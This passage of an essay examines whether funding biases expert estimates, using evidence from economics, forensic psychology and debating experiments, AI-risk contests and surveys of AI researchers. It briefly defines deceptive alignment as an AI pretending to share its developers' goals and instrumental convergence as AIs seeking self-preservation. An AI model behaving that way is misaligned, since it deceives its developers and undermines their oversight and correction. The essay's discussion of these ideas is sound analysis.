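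In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023) showed that much of the overall gap depends on a few very high estimates. With methods that give less weight to outliers, the gap in the peak effect on output of a program worth 1% of GDP fell from 0.16 percentage points to between 0.02 and 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The original study included an estimate of QE's effects that they had published while working at the Bank of England, so they had an interest in the answer. They disclosed this interest, and their calculation doesn't depend on it.

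In reply, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues argued that the outliers should count in full because they were influential papers that central bankers had cited in speeches. Two of the five papers with the largest output effects had 741 and 316 citations. When they compared low, middle and high estimates separately, central bankers' estimates were higher throughout, but the difference was mostly not significant. It was largest near the top, at 1.87 points at the 90th percentile compared with 0.77 at the 10th.

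Both sides could be right. A typical central bank paper may differ little from an academic one, while a few very favorable papers raise the average and get quoted in speeches and newspapers. A few very high p(doom) estimates distort a mean in the same way.

Selection is again a possible explanation, as Fabo and colleagues acknowledge. Economists who believe in government intervention may prefer to work at central banks, while skeptics stay at universities. Academics also have an incentive to find large effects, because they are easier to publish in journals. The European Central Bank published this criticism of central bank research in its own working paper series, so its management evidently doesn't suppress all unfavorable research.

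Education research shows a similar pattern. In 2020 Rebecca Wolf and colleagues analyzed evaluations of school programs in the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government database. They found substantially larger benefits in evaluations that the programs' developers had carried out or commissioned than in independent ones. They also found evidence that the difference wasn't simply because the developers had tested better programs.

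Sponsorship may affect policy opinions even at universities. In *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia*, Heins reposts an article describing a 2022 study, which found that university centers with fossil fuel funding supported natural gas more than other centers did. Companies could also produce this pattern by funding centers that already favored gas.

### Bias toward alarm

People can also distort evidence to serve what they think is a good cause. In 2010 the obesity researchers Mark Cope and David Allison called this "white hat bias". They checked how later papers described two trials on sugary drinks and body weight. More than two thirds of the papers exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks reduces weight.

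Allison had received money from food and drink companies, which had an obvious interest in his conclusion. But other researchers can check his claim by reading the trials and the papers that cite them, so his funding is a reason to check it rather than ignore it.

Drinks are a rare subject on which researchers have measured bias in both directions. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications about milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favorable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study. None of the 16 experiments with only industry funding reported an unfavorable result, while seven of the other 19 did. Manufacturers' studies therefore tended to favor the drinks, whereas scientists who cited the two trials tended to make sugary drinks look worse. We can't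 tell from these measurements which bias is larger, because one covers a study's findings and the other covers how people repeat them.

White hat bias is plausible among people who believe they are helping to prevent human extinction. They might repeat an alarming estimate without its qualifications, much as one academic paper turned Lugar's worldwide figure for nuclear attack into a figure for the United States. Cutting off their grants wouldn't remove the bias, because it comes from conviction. The bias can also run the other way, since someone who thinks AI will cure cancer may feel just as righteous about playing down its dangers.

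Climate research offers a more direct test of whether nonprofit money encourages alarming findings, but the test didn't work. *Conflicts of Interest, Funding Support, and Author Affiliation in Peer-Reviewed Research* (Weinkle, Glover and colleagues, 2026) examined 82 articles, published between 1994 and 2023, about climate change and the physical characteristics of hurricanes, to see whether funding, employers or declared conflicts of interest predicted what the articles found or recommended.

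A draft of the study included a finding about authors with funding from nonprofit groups, but the researchers dropped it after peer reviewers objected, as the lead author explains in *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in climate change research*. Only nine of the articles had such funding, which is a small sample, and the same person was an author of seven of them. If that person believed for good scientific reasons that climate change affects hurricanes, those seven articles would probably have said so whoever funded them.

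The published results are more closely associated with journals than with donors. Articles from 2016 or later had about 17 times the odds of finding a link between climate change and hurricanes, compared with earlier ones. Better data could explain this, and so could a growing preference among scientists or editors for positive findings. The odds also rose by 8% with each point of a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it, so a ten-point difference would roughly double them. Prestigious journals may prefer striking results, or they may attract the most convincing studies. Articles whose first author worked for a government had over five times the odds of recommending a policy, though this doesn't show that they gave higher estimates of danger.

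None of the 331 authors declared a conflict of interest, so the study couldn't test whether conflicts mattered. The Western Journal's *Rigged*, a commentary on the study, treated the missing declarations as a scandal. Weinkle herself doesn't think they were left out maliciously and blames unclear rules. She is surprised that nobody declared a conflict because insurers, reinsurers and companies that model disaster risk have worked closely with climate scientists for decades.

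These companies show that commercial interests can favor alarming findings. An insurer that persuades a regulator that hurricanes have become more dangerous may be able to charge higher premiums, just as Ginkgo Bioworks could gain from fear of epidemics. Weinkle argues that industry involvement has shaped the research that insurance regulators depend on, but the hurricane study didn't measure the size or direction of any such effect.

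### What carries over to catastrophe estimates

Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 measures how much more often industry-funded studies were favorable, not how far each one exaggerated. It would therefore be a mistake to divide a p(doom) from a foundation's grantee by 1.27. Nineteen of the papers in the review did compare effect sizes, but they reported them too differently for the results to be combined.

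Research on quantitative easing gives a sense of how large the effect could be. If central bankers made up 60% of a typical paper's authors, the original regressions imply that their estimates of its peak effect were roughly 1.6 to 4 times those of academics, depending on the measure. A fourfold exaggeration would turn a sincere 5% estimate of catastrophe into a stated 20%. That would matter a great deal to a listener, but it would explain little of the difference between people who say 0.1% and people who say 50%.

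Funding could affect probability estimates even more, because evidence constrains them less. A drug company can choose a weak comparator, but it still has to give the drug to patients, and the drug may fail. Economists have to fit data on output and prices. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of human extinction from 5% to 20% has no comparable test to pass. The medical evidence is consistent with this, since the difference between funded and unfunded work was modest in clinical trials and huge in reviews of passive smoking, where authors had much more freedom. But the tobacco industry also had an unusually strong interest in the conclusion, so that freedom may be only part of the reason.

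Bias is also easier to hide in a trial than in a stated probability. A trial's sponsor can make half a dozen small choices that no reader notices. Someone who says 20% in an interview makes a single public claim, which anyone can compare with other people's estimates or with the same person's estimate from last year. The reasons for the figure may be hidden, but listeners at least know that it is a judgment.

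Surveys and detailed risk models are more like trials. Whoever runs a survey chooses the question, whom to ask and how to summarize the answers. AI Impacts, for example, combined extinction with permanent disempowerment in one question. The effect of such choices can be even harder to see in a model, because small changes at each step multiply, as they do in Mueller's 20 steps to a terrorist bomb. With only six steps, a 50% chance at each gives an overall chance of 1.6%, while 60% gives 4.7% and 40% gives 0.4%, and nobody could call any one of the six choices dishonest.

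The direction of the bias is the hardest part to apply to AI safety research. Most of the sponsors in these studies benefited when people thought well of something they sold or did, such as a drug, a plastic, a teaching program or a bond purchase. A foundation that funds AI safety research has no product that sells better when people are frightened. The nearest equivalent is its grantmaking, so the studies of QE and school programs suggest that researchers who depend on a foundation will exaggerate how much good its grants do. In the grant formula, that would inflate the fraction of the risk that a grant removes, but it need not affect the probability of catastrophe.

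A foundation might still welcome findings that the danger is great, because they justify its program. The Bundesbank's papers suggest that researchers can follow their managers' opinions even when nobody is selling a product. Although there are only two of them, these papers are the best support in this literature for the critics' charge against philanthropic donors.

AI companies sell products, so they resemble the sponsors of the tobacco and BPA research much more closely than a foundation does. If the comparison holds, researchers funded by AI companies should tend to find those companies' systems safer than independent researchers do.

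These studies all compare people who had already taken a sponsor's money or a job with people who hadn't, so they can't distinguish selection from belief change or strategic reporting. Doing so would require randomly assigning experts to a paying side, as a few experiments have done.

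## Experiments that assigned the paying side at random

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 100 experts works for a client who wants a high estimate or for one who wants a low estimate. Before they start, the two groups' views should differ only by chance, and larger groups should differ less. If the first group then gives higher estimates, selection can't be the reason. Either the experts' beliefs changed or they reported figures they didn't believe.

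If the invented institute had picked its five staff at random, it would not have favored worried people. But with only ten people, whichever group included the person who estimated 50% would still have had the higher mean estimate, so these experiments need many participants.

Random assignment alone isn't enough to tell whether participants changed their beliefs or only reported the answers that benefited them. To separate the two, researchers can pay participants for accurate answers, or change how participants read the evidence without changing what they gain from a particular answer.

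### Forensic experts who thought a side had hired them

American courts sometimes rely on psychologists to judge whether a sex offender is likely to offend again. In real cases, experts working for the prosecution tend to report higher risk than those working for the defense. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that this could be a selection effect, because lawyers look for experts likely to support their case.

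Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues therefore ran an experiment, which they published as *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They recruited experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering free training, then paid them $400 a day to assess offenders. All 108 participants reviewed the same four case files. The researchers led some to believe that they were consulting for the prosecution and others that they were consulting for the defense, and decided at random who heard which story. (Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* mentions 118 experts, but the journal's abstract gives 108.)

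The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. For the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), they rated 20 traits and behaviors, such as lack of remorse, from 0 to 2, for a total of up to 40. The Static-99R has ten items, mostly facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average prosecution expert in that comparison gave a higher score than about 80% of the defense experts, although they had all read the same file.

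On the PCL-R, three of the four cases showed a clear effect. In those three, more than a quarter of the pairs of experts from opposite sides differed by over six points in the direction that favored their supposed clients, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). According to the article, chance should produce such a gap only 2% of the time. That seems too low, because both scores in a pair contain error. If the typical error is three points per score, as the article implies, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the expected direction about 8% of the time, less than a third of the rate the experiment found.

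The effect on the Static-99R was similar but weaker. Palo Alto University attributes this to the amount of judgment each instrument requires. Two people who count convictions in the same file should reach the same number, but they can easily disagree about whether someone feels remorse. A p(doom) estimate follows even fewer rules than a PCL-R score, so this result supports the suspicion that a client can influence such an estimate more easily than the result of a clinical trial.

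Experts also make choices after scoring. To convert a Static-99R score into a probability of reoffending, evaluators choose which group of past offenders to use for comparison and how many years to cover. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a study in which defense evaluators preferred five-year reoffending rates from routine samples, while prosecution evaluators preferred ten-year rates from high-risk samples. The study did not assign sides at random, so selection may explain part of the difference. People who give catastrophe estimates have similar choices. A figure for "this century" will be higher than one for the next ten years, even if the speaker's beliefs are the same.

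Murrie's experiment doesn't show whether the experts believed their scores. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that he and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could compare themselves with others, and that they still saw no bias in themselves. That suggests they believed their scores, though an expert who had shaded a score to please a client would probably deny it too. The experiment also had no comparison group of experts working for neither side, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defense's too low, or both.

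### Plaintiffs and defendants with the same evidence

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied how people's roles in a negotiation affect their predictions. Participants read 27 pages of material from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Each participant played either the plaintiff or the defendant, and both sides knew they had the same information. They also predicted how much a judge who had read the same material had awarded. The award was $30,560, which the participants didn't know.

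In the original experiments, plaintiffs predicted an award almost twice as large as defendants did. They had little reason to misreport their predictions, since an accurate one could earn them a small bonus.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) tested whether the bias entered while participants were reading the case. Some participants learned their role before they read it, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions (as described in Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Both groups then bargained for the same money, but pairs who had known their roles while reading settled less often. Bluffing can't explain that difference, because both groups had the same reasons to bluff. The more likely explanation is that people who already had a side paid more attention to the evidence that helped it.

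*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. How participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner called the replication successful, although their statistical analysis gave most of the weight to there being no effect. The original experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much a person's assigned role affects their willingness to settle.

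Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias. They assigned roles at random to 49 pairs of business students. They also gave half of the pairs a short note explaining that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their case, and asked them to list those in their own.

| | No list of weaknesses | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
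| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Without the list, the gap between the two sides' predictions was about 70% as large as the award. Most of that gap disappeared when students wrote the list. This also suggests that their beliefs changed, because writing the list didn't alter what anyone would gain from a favorable prediction. However, as Babcock and colleagues acknowledge, some students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

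In earlier work, the same researchers found that telling people about the bias did not reduce it. Participants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. If people who study catastrophic risk are similar, reminding them who pays their salaries won't help much, but asking them to write down the best reasons for a lower estimate might. Skeptics could write down the best reasons for a higher one.

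The participants were students with little at stake, though Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of similar biases in experienced trial lawyers and in people who negotiate teachers' contracts.

### Debaters assigned a side

Competitive debaters have more practice and care more about winning. Tournaments also assign their sides, which makes the effect of advocacy unusually easy to measure outside a laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two of them online. In each round, the debaters learned their side and the motion, such as whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement, and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they answered questions about their beliefs.

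Debaters estimated how likely it was that factual statements were true, each of which would have helped one side if true. They also estimated the probability that teams supporting the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, which separated confidence in the case from confidence in their own speaking. Lastly, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

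| Difference between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that helpful facts were true | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability of winning in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Money for a helpful charity, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for charity before the debate. After 15 minutes of preparing to argue for a side, people already thought the facts were more favorable to it. Hearing their opponents' best arguments for an hour did not reliably bring the two sides together. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again at the end of the online tournaments, the gap was still about 80% as large as right after the debates, even though the debaters had argued about other subjects in between.

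This is partly because debaters thought of more arguments for their own side. Someone who spends a career writing about how AI could cause a catastrophe, or why it couldn't, will collect arguments just as unevenly. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of practice, compared with 10 among the others, but the more experienced debaters' confidence in their side's case was just as biased.

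Judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side. If grant applicants are like debaters, those who believe that a risk is large will give more convincing pitches for work on it. A funder could then select worried people by choosing the best presentations.

The effects were about a fifth of the average size in laboratory studies of the same phenomenon. They also varied greatly by subject. The gap in factual beliefs on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism was more than three times the study's average, so that average is an uncertain guide to any topic the study didn't cover, including AI.

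### What payments for accuracy changed

Payments for accuracy did not remove the shift in either the bargaining or the debating studies. The bargaining experiments can't show whether the payments reduced it, because they had no comparison group without them. But at the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize for an accurate answer between €5 and €50.

The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but not by a statistically significant amount. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the larger prize cut the gap in factual beliefs by about five points.

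The payments were a weak deterrent to dishonesty. Under the scoring rule, a debater who believed a probability p but reported q would reduce their chance of winning the prize by (q − p)². Someone who believed 50% and reported 57% would lose 0.07², or about half a percentage point, which is worth 25 cents when the prize is €50. The researchers also paid out on only two randomly chosen answers, so a debater could have misreported a belief to look loyal at almost no expected cost.

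But debaters had little apparent reason to lie on the survey, since the judges scored them on their speeches. The larger prize did not close the gap, which is therefore modest evidence that they believed their answers. Strategic reporting is a more plausible explanation in Murrie's experiment, where nobody paid the experts for accuracy and they thought they had a client.

### How far this applies to catastrophe estimates

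In all of these experiments, people knew which answer would help their side. A prosecutor wants a high risk score, and a defendant wants a small award. A writer for a group campaigning to halt AI development is in much the same position, as is a safety researcher whose employer is about to release a model. But the experiments give little reason to expect funding to shift the estimate of a grantee whose foundation pays for good forecasts, whatever they show, unless the grantee guesses that the foundation would prefer a particular answer.

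A psychopathy score can't be converted exactly into a p(doom), but a rough calculation can indicate the size of the effect. It assumes that an expert would say 5% without any client, and that opposing clients would push that estimate up or down by the same amount. Two of the rows below also assume that experts' estimates have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

| Effect carried over | Client who wants reassurance | Client who wants alarm |
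|---|---|---|
| Debaters' 7-point gap, as a change in log-odds around 50% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Debaters' gap in standard deviations (0.26) | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Debaters' 7-point gap, added directly | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| Largest gap among forensic experts (0.85 standard deviations) | 1.9% | 13% |

By these calculations, having an alarmed client might raise a 5% estimate to between 6% and 13%. The largest increase is less than threefold, compared with up to fourfold in the research on quantitative easing. The table also shows how much the result depends on the conversion method. None of the experiments covered very unlikely events, so they don't show whether a role adds a few percentage points to a small probability or multiplies it.

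A career could have a larger effect than a day's work. The debaters changed sides between rounds, while someone at a safety organization or an AI company may defend the same position for years among colleagues who share it. But a researcher also has years, rather than a debater's hour, to meet critics and notice mistakes. The forensic experts worked for a single day, and Schwardmann and colleagues could not contact the debaters after the tournaments, so we don't know whether such shifts keep growing while people stay on one side, or how quickly they fade when people leave.

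## Whether funding has moved catastrophe estimates

Philanthropists don't assign grants at random, so the evidence on real catastrophe estimates is less direct than the evidence from the experiments. It comes from contests in which funders paid people to disagree with them, surveys of people with different sources of income, and two sudden changes in the amount of money available.

### The Future Fund's prize

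In September 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) thought it really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and also possible that they should worry more.

The prizes concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as software that could do any human's job for $25 an hour or less. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, supplied the starting estimates.

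| Claim | Starting estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

If anything, these terms made the skeptics' prizes easier to win. Suppose that 15% was the right estimate given the evidence in 2022, and that new evidence then arrived in small pieces. A sensible judge's estimate should not drift up or down on average, because it should already reflect any predictable change. If it starts at 15% and keeps moving until it hits 7% or 35%, it will hit 7% first about 71% of the time, since 0.71 × 7 + 0.29 × 35 is about 15. By the same reasoning, it would reach 3% before 75% in 83% of cases.

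That assumes the judges were impartial, but the fund's own staff made the final decisions. Beckstead and colleagues admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would recognize that they had been wrong. They therefore arranged for an outside panel of superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts in tournaments. If the panel thought the staff had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. Some readers suspected the opposite bias, that a prestigious foundation would find very gloomy conclusions embarrassing.

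Nobody learned which bias was stronger, because FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, six weeks before the contest deadline, and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes and suggested that entrants save their work for another contest.

In the comments on *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022), an entrant called porby, who had a part-time grant for AI safety, said that he would almost certainly not have written his essay without a financial incentive. He also noticed that a prize gave him a reason to hold back information so that his entry would look more original, though he published it anyway. He doesn't describe changing an estimate to suit a judge.

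### What Open Philanthropy's contest rewarded

Open Philanthropy announced a replacement contest ten days after the bankruptcy. It offered $225,000 in total, less than half of a single $500,000 prize from the Future Fund. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043, or about the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070.

A panel of Open Philanthropy employees judged the essays. Two thirds of the score depended on how much an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how well it clarified the ideas. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor their essays to one judge's opinions, but it published the range of the judges' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which ran from about 5% to about 50%.

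*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries. The last column gives the direction each title indicates.

| Prize | Winning essay | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | *AGI and the EMH* | Later AGI, because financial markets show no sign of expecting it within 30 years |
| $50,000 | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | Less danger |
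| $37,500 | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | Less danger |
| $37,500 | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover: Some Reference Class-Based Priors* | None; names a method |
| $25,000 | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | Less danger |
| $25,000 | *'Dissolving' AI Risk – Parameter Uncertainty in AI Future Forecasting* | None; names a method |

(EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe. Deceptive alignment means that an AI pretends to share its developers' goals.)

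The four essays with a clear direction won $162,500, or 72% of the money, and no title suggests that Open Philanthropy had worried too little. This is good evidence that people could earn money from the field's largest funder by arguing for less worry. It's weaker evidence that the judges preferred such arguments, because Schukraft doesn't say how many entries argued each way. If most of the 135 entries were skeptical, a fair panel would have chosen mostly skeptical winners.

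The winning essays must have affected the judges' thinking, since that was the main criterion. But Schukraft reports no new probability for any judge and no change in Open Philanthropy's grants. He warns that the judges didn't endorse every argument, and that they liked some essays for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected.

Open Philanthropy's spending on AI has grown several times over since then, but the essays may still have persuaded some people. In the earlier example of a foundation that counts only people alive today, the break-even probability was 0.25%, so a funder that lowered its estimate from 15% to 5% would still have approved the grant.

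### Paying for a tournament with low estimates

On the same day, Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament and called its results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

In the tournament, superforecasters and experts on particular risks made estimates and tried to persuade each other, but the two groups were still far apart at the end. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes the difference as roughly an order of magnitude, with the superforecasters giving the lower estimates of the risk from AI.

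Critics of the funding would expect a difference like this, since an expert on AI risk is much more likely than a superforecaster to earn a living from the subject. But funding is unlikely to explain all of it. The research on quantitative easing suggested that an employer's interests might raise an estimate up to fourfold. If the experts' figures were inflated by that much, the corrected figures would still be about two and a half times the superforecasters'.

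Selection could account for much of the rest, because people who think a risk is serious are more likely to become experts on it. Superforecasters were selected differently, for their accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is often correct. That habit may make them less accurate when they estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The tournament weakened another explanation, that the groups disagreed only because they had never heard each other's arguments.

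In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. Schukraft doesn't say whether the grantmakers already knew the results. Either way, the institute, which had just collected some of the field's best-known low estimates, received 28 times as much as all the essay winners together, and its award the following September shows that the results hadn't deterred the funder.

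However, the institute measures opinions, so its future doesn't depend on whether the answers are high or low. A researcher who personally argued that the risk was negligible would test the funder's tolerance more. The grants were also small for the funder, at $2.1 million a year, a little over 1% of what it spent on AI safety in 2024.

### AI researchers outside the safety field

If safety grants were the main reason for high estimates, researchers who don't receive them should see little danger. AI Impacts has run several large surveys of such researchers, including the 2023 survey that led to headlines about a 5% chance of extinction. It sent out the next survey in December 2024, but the results didn't appear until September 2026.

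According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, their median answer was 10% and their mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023.

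The doubling of the median looks more dramatic than it was because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10% instead, the median would have been below 10% too.

Most of these researchers are academics, and few specialize in AI safety. They had little to gain from giving any particular answer, so strategic reporting probably doesn't explain a median of 5% or 10%. The surveys are good evidence that substantial estimates are common among people whom safety donors don't pay.

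Scientific American reported that AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers thought this had influenced the survey's framing. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, pointed out that some questions told respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey but later regretted it, because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

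Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she had little reason to please funders, because money for this kind of work had been easy to find. This isn't very reassuring, since it might be easy to find because sympathetic donors like the results. She is more convincing when she points out that AI Impacts spent much of the money on paying respondents about $50 each, to persuade busy and uninterested people to answer. A group that wanted a frightening result would have done better to save roughly $100,000 and rely on volunteers.

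AI Impacts also has good evidence that worried volunteers didn't produce the 5% median in 2023. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave estimates above the median, removing them would move the median to what had been about the 45th percentile, which was still 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little.

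These checks can't show whether the wording raised everyone's answers. AI Impacts randomly gave respondents different versions of the question, and the median answer in 2023 was 5% or 10% depending on the version, but its own team wrote every version. A better test would give half the respondents a question written by a critic such as Dietterich. If the funder's influence worked through the wording, that half should give lower answers.

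AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in 2023 and 2024, so biased wording is unlikely to explain the rise. Progress in AI is a more obvious explanation, but the response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so a change in who replied may have contributed.

Survey results can also spread through AI chatbots, which the surveys' sponsors didn't plan. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI language models in November 2026 and got a median answer of 10%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so some of them were probably repeating published estimates. Someone who asks several chatbots and gets about 10% each time may mistake this for agreement among independent sources. This amplifies the original survey's results and makes its wording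 matter more.

### Comparing the field with outsiders

Severin Field compared safety researchers directly with other AI specialists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people and asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He didn't ask for probabilities. These were the average scores for four of the statements:

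| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, but very few safety researchers took part. All nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of them came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded Field's survey. The industry averages fit a group of 14, so the small differences between industry and academia may be due to chance.

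Field's results can't show whether people join a safety fellowship because they are worried or become worried once they are there. Field suspects that skeptics often don't know the arguments, because people who knew AI safety's technical terms were less likely to think the risk overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23 for the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Familiarity with the term therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinions. The influence may also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to learn the terms.

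Field ran a small experiment on belief change. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including a vivid scenario about the near future and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the texts had similar effects. With only 87 people left in the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, he could easily have missed a modest effect. A five-minute reading is also a poor test of how years in a job affect beliefs.

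People who work for the same funder don't all give the same estimate. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people at AI safety organizations and asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Four Open Philanthropy employees answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Two years later, the range among the contest's judges was almost the same.

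People who share an employer evidently don't have to agree. But no judge gave an estimate below about 5%, whereas at least half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 5% or less. Part of the difference comes from the question, because the judges had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The rest looks like selection. If Open Philanthropy hires few people with very low estimates, its staff can disagree by a factor of ten and still be unrepresentative.

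Self-selection can also happen without funding. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard University that answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

| Group | When | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
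| AI researchers | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | More than two years after the 2023 survey | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Leaders at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | 25% | 34% |

The summit figures cover the period before 2100 and come from 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers. The groups answered somewhat different questions at different times. Even so, an audience that chose to spend an evening on the subject gave a median about twice that of the field's leaders, many of whom depend on its grants. Selecting people by interest alone can apparently produce a gap at least as large as the one critics attribute to money.

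### The FTX collapse

The sudden loss of FTX funding in November 2022 might seem to offer a cleaner test. If people had been exaggerating to please FTX's donors, their estimates should have fallen after the money disappeared.

But OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The release gave people an obvious reason to raise their estimates that winter, and any increase could have hidden a fall caused by the loss of money. AI Impacts' surveys show how much opinion changed even among researchers with no connection to FTX. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In 2023 they moved that date to 2047, but their answers about existential risk were similar in both years.

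Comparing two groups could remove some of this confusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who lost FTX grants raised their average estimate from 20% to 24% that winter, while similar people with secure funding went from 20% to 26%. ChatGPT affected both groups, so the two-point difference would roughly measure the effect of losing the money. The comparison would have to include people who left the field after losing their grants, because if the least worried left and weren't counted, the first group's average could rise and hide the effect.

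Even this comparison would have two weaknesses. FTX's failure removed funding, but it also revealed a fraud by one of the most prominent supporters of existential risk work, which might have led some people to doubt his other ideas. And researchers who lost FTX grants often had to turn to Open Philanthropy or another donor who took AI risk seriously. If they had been exaggerating for one funder, they had a reason to continue for the next, as nuclear groups did when MacArthur left.

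### The surge of 2026

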